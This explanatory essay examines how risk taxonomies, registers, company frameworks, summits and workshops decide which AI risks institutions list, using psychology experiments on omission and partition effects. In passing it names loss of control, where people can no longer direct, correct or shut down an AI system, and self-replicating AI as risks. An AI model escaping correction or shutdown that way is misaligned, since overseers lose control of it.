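# How framing exercises narrow or widen the set of AI risks institutions consider

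## How the setup of an exercise decides which risks are listed

A framing exercise is any organised activity that fixes which risks an institution will consider. For artificial intelligence (AI), these exercises include taxonomies, risk registers, company safety frameworks, scenario exercises, summit agendas and one-day workshops. The possible harms range from a chatbot giving bad medical advice to a model helping someone build a biological weapon. No ministry or company can study them all, so somebody draws up a list, which then tends to determine how money, staff and legal duties are assigned.

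Organisations settle much of the list of risks before they look at the evidence on any single harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes an early planning stage in which an organisation decides which kinds of impact to emphasise, whom to consult and how much risk to accept. These choices can leave a risk off the list before anyone scores it.

### The exercises and their uses

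A taxonomy is a list of risks sorted into named categories. Officials use one as a checklist when they search for risks, and as a shared vocabulary when several teams compare findings. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK Government's manual for central departments, provides a set of common risk categories and warns that they are not comprehensive.

A risk register is a maintained list of risks, each with an owner and usually a score for likelihood and impact. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), government departments own the entries in the UK's national register and have to assess them, so a risk with no entry may also have no one responsible for it. Ziosi and colleagues add that a good register records the scope and assumptions behind the search, along with later changes. Without that record, an outsider who notices that a risk is missing can't find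 out why.

A company frontier framework is a developer's published policy on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve developers had published one by December 2025. Most of the twelve rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. A company builds tests for the capabilities it has named, so these categories guide how it spends its testing budget. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a California law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it.

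In a scenario exercise, people work through several imagined futures and ask what each would mean for their plans. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) describes scenarios as stories about how the outside world might develop. Policymakers mostly use them to stress-test policies, checking whether a policy would hold up in every story. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports on one such set, which looks ahead to 2030 and ranges from slower AI progress than expected to a take-off. Scenario exercises don't always produce a list of risks, but they test policies only against the harms that appear in the stories.

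The topics that governments agree to discuss at an international summit shape the declarations they sign and the work they commission afterwards. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England started a recurring scientific assessment, whose second edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). According to METR, sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frontier frameworks. Lawmakers in California and the European Union later built on those frameworks, so the choice of topic at a summit can eventually influence legislation.

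### Six framing choices

A framing choice is a decision, made before or during an exercise, that includes some risks and excludes others. Six such choices come up often.

One choice in setting up an exercise is which AI systems to include. Bengio and colleagues cover general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of tasks. Their report therefore excludes a narrow program that scores benefit claims, however much damage it does. The boundary is also hard to draw for products that combine models and software from several firms. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list such dependencies, and they expect risks to go unseen where one firm's component meets another's.

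Setting up an exercise also means deciding which kinds of harm count, and to whom. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Cohere, which also develops language models, names malware, child sexual exploitation and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. An exercise can also consider few or many groups of people. An engineering standard that Ziosi and colleagues cite uses self-driving cars as its example and lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among those affected.

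An exercise may also limit risks to events with a start and an end, or it may include slow processes. UK officials call the two kinds acute and chronic, and they class AI itself as chronic. Emergency planners have a reason to prefer events, because they can rehearse a response to an explosion more easily than to a gradual loss of skills.

Exercises exclude many risks by setting thresholds for severity, likelihood, novelty or measurability. Cabinet Office guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) sets out thresholds for the internal assessment behind the national register. A non-malicious risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, and one that scored zero in several categories of impact was unlikely to be included. Officials could also reject a risk if there was too little evidence to assess it. Companies apply similar tests. Measurability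 is one of OpenAI's five criteria for the capabilities it tracks, and Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere leaves out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI on the ground that research on their likelihood is methodologically immature. That is a respectable reason, but it can become circular, because a harm left off the list for lack of research may then not get the funding needed to study it.

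A focus on what can be measured also favours some kinds of harm over others. Capability thresholds work for questions such as whether a model can write an effective cyberattack. Ziosi and colleagues argue that they are poorly suited to harms to fundamental rights, because testing what a model can do will not reveal those harms.

The time horizon matters most when a technology is changing fast. The older Cabinet Office guidance used a two-year horizon. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but still only two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. The shorter window makes the estimates more reliable, but it excludes an attack that will become possible in the third year, even if the defence takes three years to build.

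The last choice is who takes part. Participants propose the risks to be considered, and later filtering cannot add a harm that none of them proposed. According to the UK Government's guide, panels from industry, charities, local bodies and universities review the national risks to avoid groupthink. People affected by AI systems are harder to include. Many frameworks recommend consulting them, but Ziosi and colleagues judge the methods for doing so to be limited or underused.

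### A ministry workshop with twelve candidates

A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how these choices combine. A ministry's staff and some outside experts spend a morning proposing AI harms and list twelve. For each harm, they note whether it would happen suddenly, whether it could happen within two years, and how many people it would kill in its worst plausible version. For slow harms, they count the deaths in a single year.

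| Candidate harm | Sudden event? | Within two years? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack shuts down hospital networks | Yes | Yes | 300 |
| Faulty AI control blacks out the power grid | Yes | Yes | 120 |
| Fake emergency broadcast causes a crush | Yes | Yes | 30 |
| Automated trading crashes the markets | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Attackers release an AI-designed pathogen | Yes | No | 50,000 |
| Operators lose control of an AI system | Yes | No | 5,000 |
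| Hospitals follow wrong AI triage advice | No | Yes | 400 |
| Chatbot companions contribute to suicides | No | Yes | 60 |
| Officials wrongly refuse benefits on AI advice | No | Yes | 20 |
| People make sexual images of others without consent | No | Yes | 5 |
| Employers replace workers on a large scale | No | No | 50 |
| A few firms gain outsized political power | No | No | 0 |

In the afternoon the facilitator applies three filters. The first keeps only sudden events, which leaves the top six rows. The second keeps only harms that could happen within two years, which removes the pathogen and the loss of control. The third keeps only events with at least 100 deaths, which removes the fake broadcast and the trading crash. The ministry is left with two risks, the hospital cyberattack and the blackout. Wrong triage advice would kill more people than either, but the first filter removed it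 before anyone had looked at the deaths column.

Lowering the minimum death toll has a limited effect. At 25 deaths, the fake broadcast returns and the list has three entries. Even at zero, triage advice stays off the list because it doesn't involve a sudden event. Changing the other filters has a larger effect. Suppose the pathogen and the loss of control are both possible within five years. With a five-year horizon and the minimum back at 100 deaths, the list has four entries, and the two new ones have by far the highest death tolls. If the ministry instead keeps the two-year horizon and drops the requirement that the event be sudden, triage advice joins the original two.

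The order of the questions affects what people see during the exercise, though with fixed yes-or-no tests it cannot change the final list, since a harm has to pass all three. If the group applies the 100-death minimum first, five harms remain on the board. Somebody then has to remove a harm that would cause 400 deaths because they would occur gradually, and doing this in front of colleagues at least gives them a chance to object.

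The order of the filters changes the list itself when one of them ranks risks against each other. Suppose the ministry can work on only three risks, so it replaces the floor with an instruction to keep the three deadliest. If that step comes last, the list is the cyberattack, the blackout and the fake broadcast. If it comes first, it keeps the pathogen, the loss of control and the triage advice. The sudden-event filter then removes the triage advice and the two-year filter removes the other two, leaving the list empty.

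Participants can also get a chronic risk past the filters by describing it as a sudden event. If someone asks what a sudden version of bad triage would look like, the group might describe a faulty software update that misdirects patients in forty hospitals in one week. If they put the toll at 150, this version passes all three original filters. The guidance from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry contains a milder form of this rewording. Departments had to describe a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a set period so that officials could compare it with discrete events.

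### When an omission is a blind spot

Every list leaves some risks out, so a missing risk does not prove that the exercise failed. An omission counts as a blind spot only if it meets four criteria.

1. Someone had named the risk in public at the time.
2. An identifiable framing choice left it out.
3. Nobody else in the institution was handling it.
4. Later evidence shows that it is serious.

The first test guards against hindsight, since it is unfair to blame a workshop in 2018 for missing a risk that no one had yet described. The second separates a fault in the setup from forgetfulness, which needs a different remedy. In the imaginary ministry, the triage advice passes both tests because participants proposed it that morning and the sudden-event filter removed it. Whether it was a blind spot depends on the other two tests. If the health department already has a team that checks triage software,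 leaving it off the list was not a blind spot, because the ministry only avoided duplicating that team's work.

Real omissions can fail the third test in the same way. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the national register treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science department kept its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. By his account, the gap in the national register reflected a division of labour. But that defence depends on the work behind it, and an entry in a second register does not show that anyone has prepared a response.

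Bengio and colleagues offer a clearer example of sound prioritising. Their 2026 edition dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They announced the change and explained that they wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high, and to complement the work of other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. The omission is defensible as long as those other bodies cover the dropped subjects.

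The fourth test is the hardest to apply. AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that these may reflect public attention more than probability or severity. A rare catastrophe may not appear in the databases. Evidence that a risk is serious therefore has to include experiments and near misses as well as harms that have already occurred, and for some risks nobody can tell yet how serious they are.

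### Short lists and long lists

People who design these exercises disagree about how many risks a list should include. One argument for a short list is that attention is limited. The UK Government's *Orange Book* acknowledges that each risk may be important but says some form of measurement is necessary, because a board has to compare risks to decide what to do first. The guidance from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes the national assessment as "pragmatically selective" and tells departments to avoid including several scenarios with similar consequences. Leaving out a cause also matters less where planners prepare for effects, since stockpiles and emergency teams are useful in a blackout whether or not anyone foresaw its cause.

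The argument for a long list is that nobody can rank a risk they have not thought of. Koessler and Schuett, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, recommend using taxonomies to reduce blind spots, but warn that a taxonomy takes a long time to build and may look more complete than it is. Short lists are most dangerous when nothing prompts the people who use them to look again, which is fairly close to the situation at the twelve companies Stelling and colleagues examined. Nine monitor only two to four areas of risk, most without explaining what they left out, and none of the twelve commits to a process for finding new kinds of risk.

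An institution can search widely for risks and then act on only a few, provided it keeps a record of the rest. Under the older UK guidance, officials placed rejected risks "under review" for later consideration. This answers much of the objection to short lists if someone does go back to the rejected risks. It doesn't help with a harm that was never raised. For those harms, the disagreement depends on whether people who work from a list notice that something is missing from it, which psychologists had begun to measure by 1978.

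## Experiments on what people overlook when a list omits it, 1978 to 2025

### A fault tree with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, with related causes grouped on the same branch. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein used one to test whether people notice what a list leaves out. They showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

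Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All three groups were told that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. Students who allowed for the missing branches should have counted those failures under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, along with those of a repeat with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

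| Who saw a shortened tree | People | "All other problems" with full allowance for the missing branches | With no allowance | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 29 | 46.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 61.1% | 16.7% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 16 | 44.1% | 9.7% | 21.5% |

The full-allowance figure is the combined share that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches and "all other problems". The no-allowance figure is the share "all other problems" would get if people forgot the missing branches and divided the 100 failures among the rest in the same proportions as before. The first group of students came very close to the no-allowance figure. They put 14 failures in 100 under "all other problems", when the full-allowance figure was about 47, and the battery's share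 rose from 26 to 43.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 40% of the missing failures into "all other problems", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved 16%. The mechanics still overlooked more than half of what the tree left out, even though they repaired cars for a living. Only 29 mechanics took part, 13 of them with the full tree, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

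The "correct" figures in this experiment were other people's estimates, not counts of real breakdowns, so the results show that answers depend on the diagram but not which answers were most accurate. They also give a reason to doubt that a warning about gaps, like the one in the UK's *Orange Book*, is enough, because the students ignored nearly the same warning just after reading it.

A second study got the same result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. If the same holds for AI, a short list of risks would hide particular harms and also make the technology as a whole look safer.

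Psychologists have proposed several reasons for the effect. Causes missing from the diagram may not come to mind. People may also be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a fault from a missing branch under one they can see. Or they may trust the diagram and assume it includes everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations, partly by varying how credible the cover story was. Prompts to think of more causes would help when causes don't come to mind, and clearer definitions would help when people are unsure where a cause belongs. But the main problem with a ministry's official taxonomy may be that people assume it is complete, because they have good reason to trust it.

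### Support theory and the effect of splitting a risk

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

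P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also assumes that if someone unpacks A into separate parts, the parts together have at least as much support as A had as a single phrase, and usually more. Naming a part reminds people of it or makes it seem more important.

Suppose an official has to judge whether AI will cause a serious harm next year. In this invented example, "AI causes a serious harm" has a support of 4 and "AI causes no serious harm" has 6, so the official's estimate is 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%. A colleague then replaces the first description with four items: a cyberattack (support 3), wrong medical advice (2.5), fraud with cloned voices (2) and the failure of an automated control system (1.5). Assume that these four don't overlap and cover every serious harm AI could cause. Their support adds up to 9, so the estimate rises to 9 / (9 + 6), or 60%, even though the official has learned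 nothing new about AI.

Unpacking the other side has the opposite effect. If the colleague leaves "AI causes a serious harm" as one phrase and spells out the ways things could go well, support for "no serious harm" might rise from 6 to 10. The estimate then falls to 4 / 14, or 29%. Someone can therefore make a risk look larger or smaller without saying anything false, by choosing which side to spell out.

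The fault tree results fit this account. When the researchers removed the ignition branch, ignition faults still fell under the vague phrase "all other problems", but they were no longer named and lost most of their support.

Splitting a risk can also push it down an institution's ranking, because each part is ranked separately. In the example, splitting AI harm into four items raises its total from 40% to 60%, but the largest item, the cyberattack, gets only 3 / 15, or 20%. If the official puts the chance of a serious flood at 30%, AI harm ranks above the flood as a single item, but each of the four parts ranks below it. A survey with a single AI item, such as the World Economic Forum's, could therefore understate total concern about AI and still rank AI higher than it would rank any of the parts.

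Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking had a stronger effect on estimates of probability than on estimates of frequency. This suggests asking experts how many hospitals in 100 would suffer a given failure, rather than how likely it is. That is at best a partial remedy, since the students in the car experiment estimated frequencies and still missed most of what had been left out.

### How the number of categories shifts an estimate

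How an exercise divides up the possibilities can change an estimate even when no new cause comes to mind. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggest in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability, then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. Psychologists call the equal starting probabilities an ignorance prior and the resulting bias partition dependence.

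Someone might believe that misuse and accidents each account for half of all serious AI harm, then see a list with five kinds of misuse and one item for accidents. Dividing the harm equally among the six items would give accidents 17%. If the person starts there and adjusts halfway to 50%, they will answer 33%. On a list with one item for misuse and five kinds of accident, the same person would start at 83% and answer 67%, doubling their estimate for accidents because the categories changed.

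Fox and Clemen ran five studies of the bias toward giving each listed category an equal share of the probability. The bias appeared with both separate events and continuous quantities, and it shrank as people knew more about the subject. Leading experts in decision analysis still showed it, despite their skill in making estimates. Fox and Clemen also found that older explanations for the fault-tree result, including the ease with which named causes come to mind, could not fully account for their results. Because experts have little experience of the newest AI capabilities, they may stay closer to equal shares when estimating AI risks than they would for floods.

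The wording of a question can have a similar effect without any list. In 2003 Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the next week, and asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday. The events are identical, but the first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. Across questions of this kind, 49% of people given the second sort of wording gave the equal-shares answer, compared with 19% of those given the first. In another of their studies, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter and judged the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% with the wording that suggested two possibilities and 23% with the other.

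These samples were small, and a larger replication found weaker effects. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans. The bias appeared again in most scenarios, including the one about the job candidate. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, counts one effect that matched the original in size, seven that were smaller and two that could not be distinguished from zero.

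One of the scenarios without consistent support is the most relevant to institutions, because participants had to act on their estimates. In the original study, 23% accepted a risky bet under one wording and 11% under the other, a barely significant difference that did not reliably appear in the replication. Other evidence on choices is mixed. Ding and Feldman mention an experiment in which people spread their choice of sweets across the bowls, a result that one team failed to replicate and another replicated. They also cite a study in which experimenters grouped job applicants by a criterion such as gender or university, and experienced recruiters then chose a set that was more varied on that criterion. The evidence that categories change people's estimates is firmer than the evidence that they change decisions.

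A modest shift can still matter where an institution applies a cut-off. If a register includes only risks above a certain likelihood, a form whose layout slightly lowers an estimate can exclude a risk near the cut-off.

### What people leave out of their own lists

People also overlook a lot when they start from a blank page. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney asked people to write down their objectives for an important decision of their own, then showed them a longer list and had them mark every objective that mattered to them. In three studies, participants had failed to produce nearly half of the objectives they later marked. Ticking a box takes little effort, so they may not have cared much about some of the objectives they marked. But they rated the objectives they had missed as almost as important as the ones they had thought of, and a case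 study at a technology firm gave similar results.

The fault tree research showed that a list draws attention away from what it omits, but people with no list also omit a great deal. A sensible compromise is to have participants write down the harms they can think of before they see a taxonomy. The taxonomy can then remind them of harms they forgot without discouraging them from proposing ones it lacks.

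The harms people think of unaided are also a skewed selection. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged how often 41 causes of death occur. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, though diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also rated homicide about as common as death from stroke, which was 11 times as common. They generally overestimated dramatic causes of death and underestimated quiet ones that kill one person at a time.

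News coverage had the same slant. Two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease. People's estimates of how common a cause of death was correlated closely with its coverage, even after the researchers controlled for its actual frequency. The correlation cannot establish whether coverage shapes judgment or follows what readers already find important. Either way, a workshop that starts with whatever comes to mind will tend to favour sudden events before anyone deliberately selects for them.

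Groups do not automatically fill the gaps in their members' lists. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good qualities and four bad ones. When every member knew all of these, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In another condition, each member knew all four bad qualities but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. These groups could still have assembled the complete list by talking, but only 24% of them chose the best candidate.

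Group members tended to discuss what they all knew, and much of what only one person knew never came up or was ignored. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012) and confirmed that groups mentioned far more shared than unshared information.

The result suggests that inviting a wider range of people, the usual remedy for narrow lists, may not be enough. A review panel like those the UK Government uses can include the only person who knows about a harm and still never discuss it. In the imaginary ministry workshop, that person might be a nurse who has watched colleagues defer to faulty triage software. If the facilitator collects written proposals before the discussion, the nurse's concern at least reaches the board.

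### Whether talk of extinction reduces concern about other harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested whether warnings that AI could wipe out humanity distract people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They found little evidence of this. The claim is a common criticism of AI policy, and it seems to follow from the findings above if attention is limited.

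Three experiments in 2024 included 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how large its impact would be.

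The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a less certain 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

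One result suggested that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the conventional level of significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a 0.11-point increase, which was indistinguishable from zero. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably due to chance, though the study can't exclude a small effect.

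Concern about one AI risk does not appear to reduce concern about others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, draws this conclusion from the experiment and treats the distraction claim as refuted. Hoes, more cautiously, told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that concern rises when campaigners describe harms close to people's own lives, such as lost jobs and strained relationships.

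These results are compatible with the fault-tree experiment because the two studies measured different things. Students given a shortened tree had to think of the missing causes themselves. Hoes and Gilardi named the immediate harms in their questions and asked every participant to rate them, including those who had just read about extinction. Their study measured whether one worry weakens another when people are prompted to consider both. An omission effect would be more likely to appear if people read the same headlines and then wrote their own lists of AI risks.

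The scoring also differed. The students had to divide exactly 100 failures, so anything they took from one branch had to go to another, while participants in the later study could give every risk a high rating. Ministries face both situations at different times. A minister who attends a summit on catastrophic risks can remain just as worried about biased benefit decisions, as Hoes and Gilardi would predict. But if the agenda has no item on benefits, nobody may ask for the minister's view, and when the budget is fixed, spending more on one risk leaves less for the others.

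### What may not carry over to ministries and companies

The participants in most of these experiments were students or online volunteers who answered once and had nothing at stake. An institution spends months on a list, sends it to reviewers and can correct it the following year. These steps protect against omissions, provided the reviewers do more than comment on the draft. A reviewer who receives a finished list is in much the same position as the mechanics, who knew enough to spot the missing branches but mostly did not.

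Slovic and colleagues collected cases from outside the laboratory in which experts overlooked a path to disaster. The designers of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama gave it five emergency cooling systems, but the electrical cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Accidents to coal miners had long been recognised as a harm of burning coal, while the damage from acid rain took much longer to discover. Slovic and colleagues picked cases where something had gone wrong, so the cases show that professional review can miss a serious omission, but not how often expert lists are incomplete.

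The car experiment also started from an agreed full tree, which the researchers could shorten and compare with the original, but there is no agreed full tree for AI risk. An outsider can point to a harm that one list includes and another omits, but nobody can calculate what share of the total danger belongs under "all other problems".

The largest difference is motive, because the students had no reason to want the ignition branch left out. A company that adds a dangerous capability to its framework must pay to test for it, and a department that adds a risk to a register may have to pay for the response. Some omissions in real lists will be oversights of the kind psychologists have measured, but others will be deliberate, and a more complete checklist would do little to change those.

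## The first AI risk workshops and harm taxonomies, 2017 to 2022

### The Oxford workshop on malicious use

In February 2017 researchers met in Oxford for a two-day workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The title covered only people who intend harm, which excluded most of the ways AI can cause harm. The organisers chose this narrow scope deliberately, and the resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), sets out the exclusions.

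Miles Brundage, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, chaired the meeting. Of the 36 listed participants, 11 gave one of those two institutes as an affiliation. Others came from universities, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and policy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Between them they knew about AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Nobody gave a government department, trade union or welfare charity as an affiliation. That was reasonable for a workshop about attackers, but the same group would have been less able to list harms in workplaces or benefit offices.

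The first day began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that focused on neglected risks. In the afternoon, small groups discussed security domains and attack scenarios, then possible defences. Some participants returned the next day and voted on which defences seemed useful and tractable. The published account of the workshop mentions no similar vote on the risks.

The report sorts attacks into three domains by what they threaten: digital security (computer systems), physical security (people and infrastructure), and political security (a society's ability to hold truthful debates and carry out legitimate policies). In one physical scenario, an attacker hides a bomb in a common model of cleaning robot. The robot joins a ministry's own robots and explodes when it recognises the finance minister. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap and defend them only as "a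 useful structure for our analysis".

The political domain made the report broader than a study of hacking because it covered state surveillance and faked videos of leaders. But some deliberate harms still didn't fit well into any of the report's domains. For example, someone who makes a fake sexual image of a colleague means to hurt her, but doesn't break into a computer, physically injure her or threaten public debate.

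Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They left out indirect threats, such as mass unemployment. They also left out threats that arise when nobody is malicious, such as AI developers cutting corners on safety to beat their rivals, or faster autonomous weapons causing a conflict to escalate. They called these threats "real, important, and urgent" and wanted more research on them. They concentrated on attackers because earlier work had paid more attention to unintentional harms such as biased algorithms. That is a good reason to leave out bias, but it doesn't explain why they left out races between developers.

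### Misuse, accident and structure

Many people who wrote about AI risk at the time sorted risks into misuse, in which someone uses AI unethically, usually with malicious intent, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way its designers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these categories leave out structural risks, which arise from how AI changes incentives, markets or the balance of power. Allan Dafoe had attended the Oxford workshop and co-written its 2018 report, which set these risks aside.

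Their main example concerns nuclear deterrence. A country can deter a surprise attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, and AI could weaken this deterrence by making hidden weapons easier to find. An example with invented numbers shows how this could start a war. Countries A and B each have ten missile submarines, and each submarine can destroy ten cities. With older sensors, a surprise attack by A would sink only two of B's submarines, and the other eight would destroy 80 of A's cities in retaliation. If A waits, it loses 100 cities if B attacks first and none if B never attacks.

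A leader who wants to lose as few of A's cities as possible should strike first only if the chance of an attack by B is above 80%. Now suppose an AI system learns to track submarines, so that A could sink nine of B's ten. A would then lose only ten cities by striking first, and the threshold would fall to 10%. In a crisis where the leader puts the chance of an attack at 20%, A would lose an average of 20 cities by waiting. That is far fewer than the 80 it would have lost by striking first without the system, but more than the ten it would lose by striking first with it. If B has the same system, its leader can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to expect an attack from the other.

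Nobody in this example misuses AI, and the tracking system works as its designers intended. Punishing malicious users wouldn't help, and making the system more accurate would increase the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think such cases call for shared rules and institutions, though they add that the plausibility of the nuclear scenario "remains to be seen". They apply the same reasoning to monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy, which can all result from ordinary commercial decisions.

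They also argue that structural pressures can cause what look like accidents. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. An institution that filed the crash under "accident" might pay for better cameras and leave the pressure in place. It therefore seems more useful to ask how structure contributes to every risk than to treat it as a third category beside misuse and accident.

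The categories also affect who gets blamed. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter places negligent but unintended harms between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that the word "accident" can still imply blame, as it did for Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. A company might therefore prefer the structural label. In the Uber case both descriptions are partly true, because the engineers were under pressure and also chose to disable the brake.

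The two-way split remained in use after the criticism. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, still describes misuse and accident as the categories people often use. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had recommended bringing more social scientists and historians into AI policy, since they study how wars and segregation can arise without anyone intending them. That would have changed who took part in framing exercises as well as which categories the exercises used.

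### Impact statements at the NeurIPS conference

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. This was in effect a large framing exercise, in which each paper's authors decided for themselves which harms to consider.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out. The organisers had told authors they could write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical or had no particular use in view. A quarter of theory papers took that option, compared with 2% of papers on applications. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from the OpenAI team that introduced the language model GPT-3, and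 it discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) records the kinds of impact mentioned in a random sample of 300 statements.

| Kind of impact | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
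| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

The shares include benefits as well as harms, so they overstate how often authors named harms. For example, the 19% includes any team that said its method would protect privacy. Efficiency, the most common kind of impact, was mainly a technical goal, and some authors never explained how it would affect anyone outside the field.

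Nanayakkara and colleagues identified 11 kinds of impact. None was about weapons, loss of control or users becoming dependent on AI products, although individual authors raised military use. Some statements mentioned no negative consequences. Others repeated the organisers' suggested sentence for theoretical work, which stated that the work had no foreseeable consequences for society. In 9% of the sample, authors argued that their work was too theoretical to have foreseeable or harmful consequences. In another 10%, authors described their work as theoretical but still named indirect or possible effects.

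Some authors reasoned that their paper only improved on existing methods and was therefore unlikely to make misuse easier. Each claim can be true even if hundreds of small improvements together make misuse much easier. The organisers asked for one statement per paper, so no author was asked to describe the combined effect, and a structural risk could go unreported even if every team answered honestly.

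Authors also had little incentive to search thoroughly for risks. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which most authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and they suggest that researchers may prefer to discuss risks that are minor or don't threaten their own interests. They also found that words meaning "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, compared with 3.6 for words meaning "negative", though they call this a crude measure. Authors also came from a narrow range of regions. Two-thirds of the papers had an author at a North American institution, and only three had one at an African institution.

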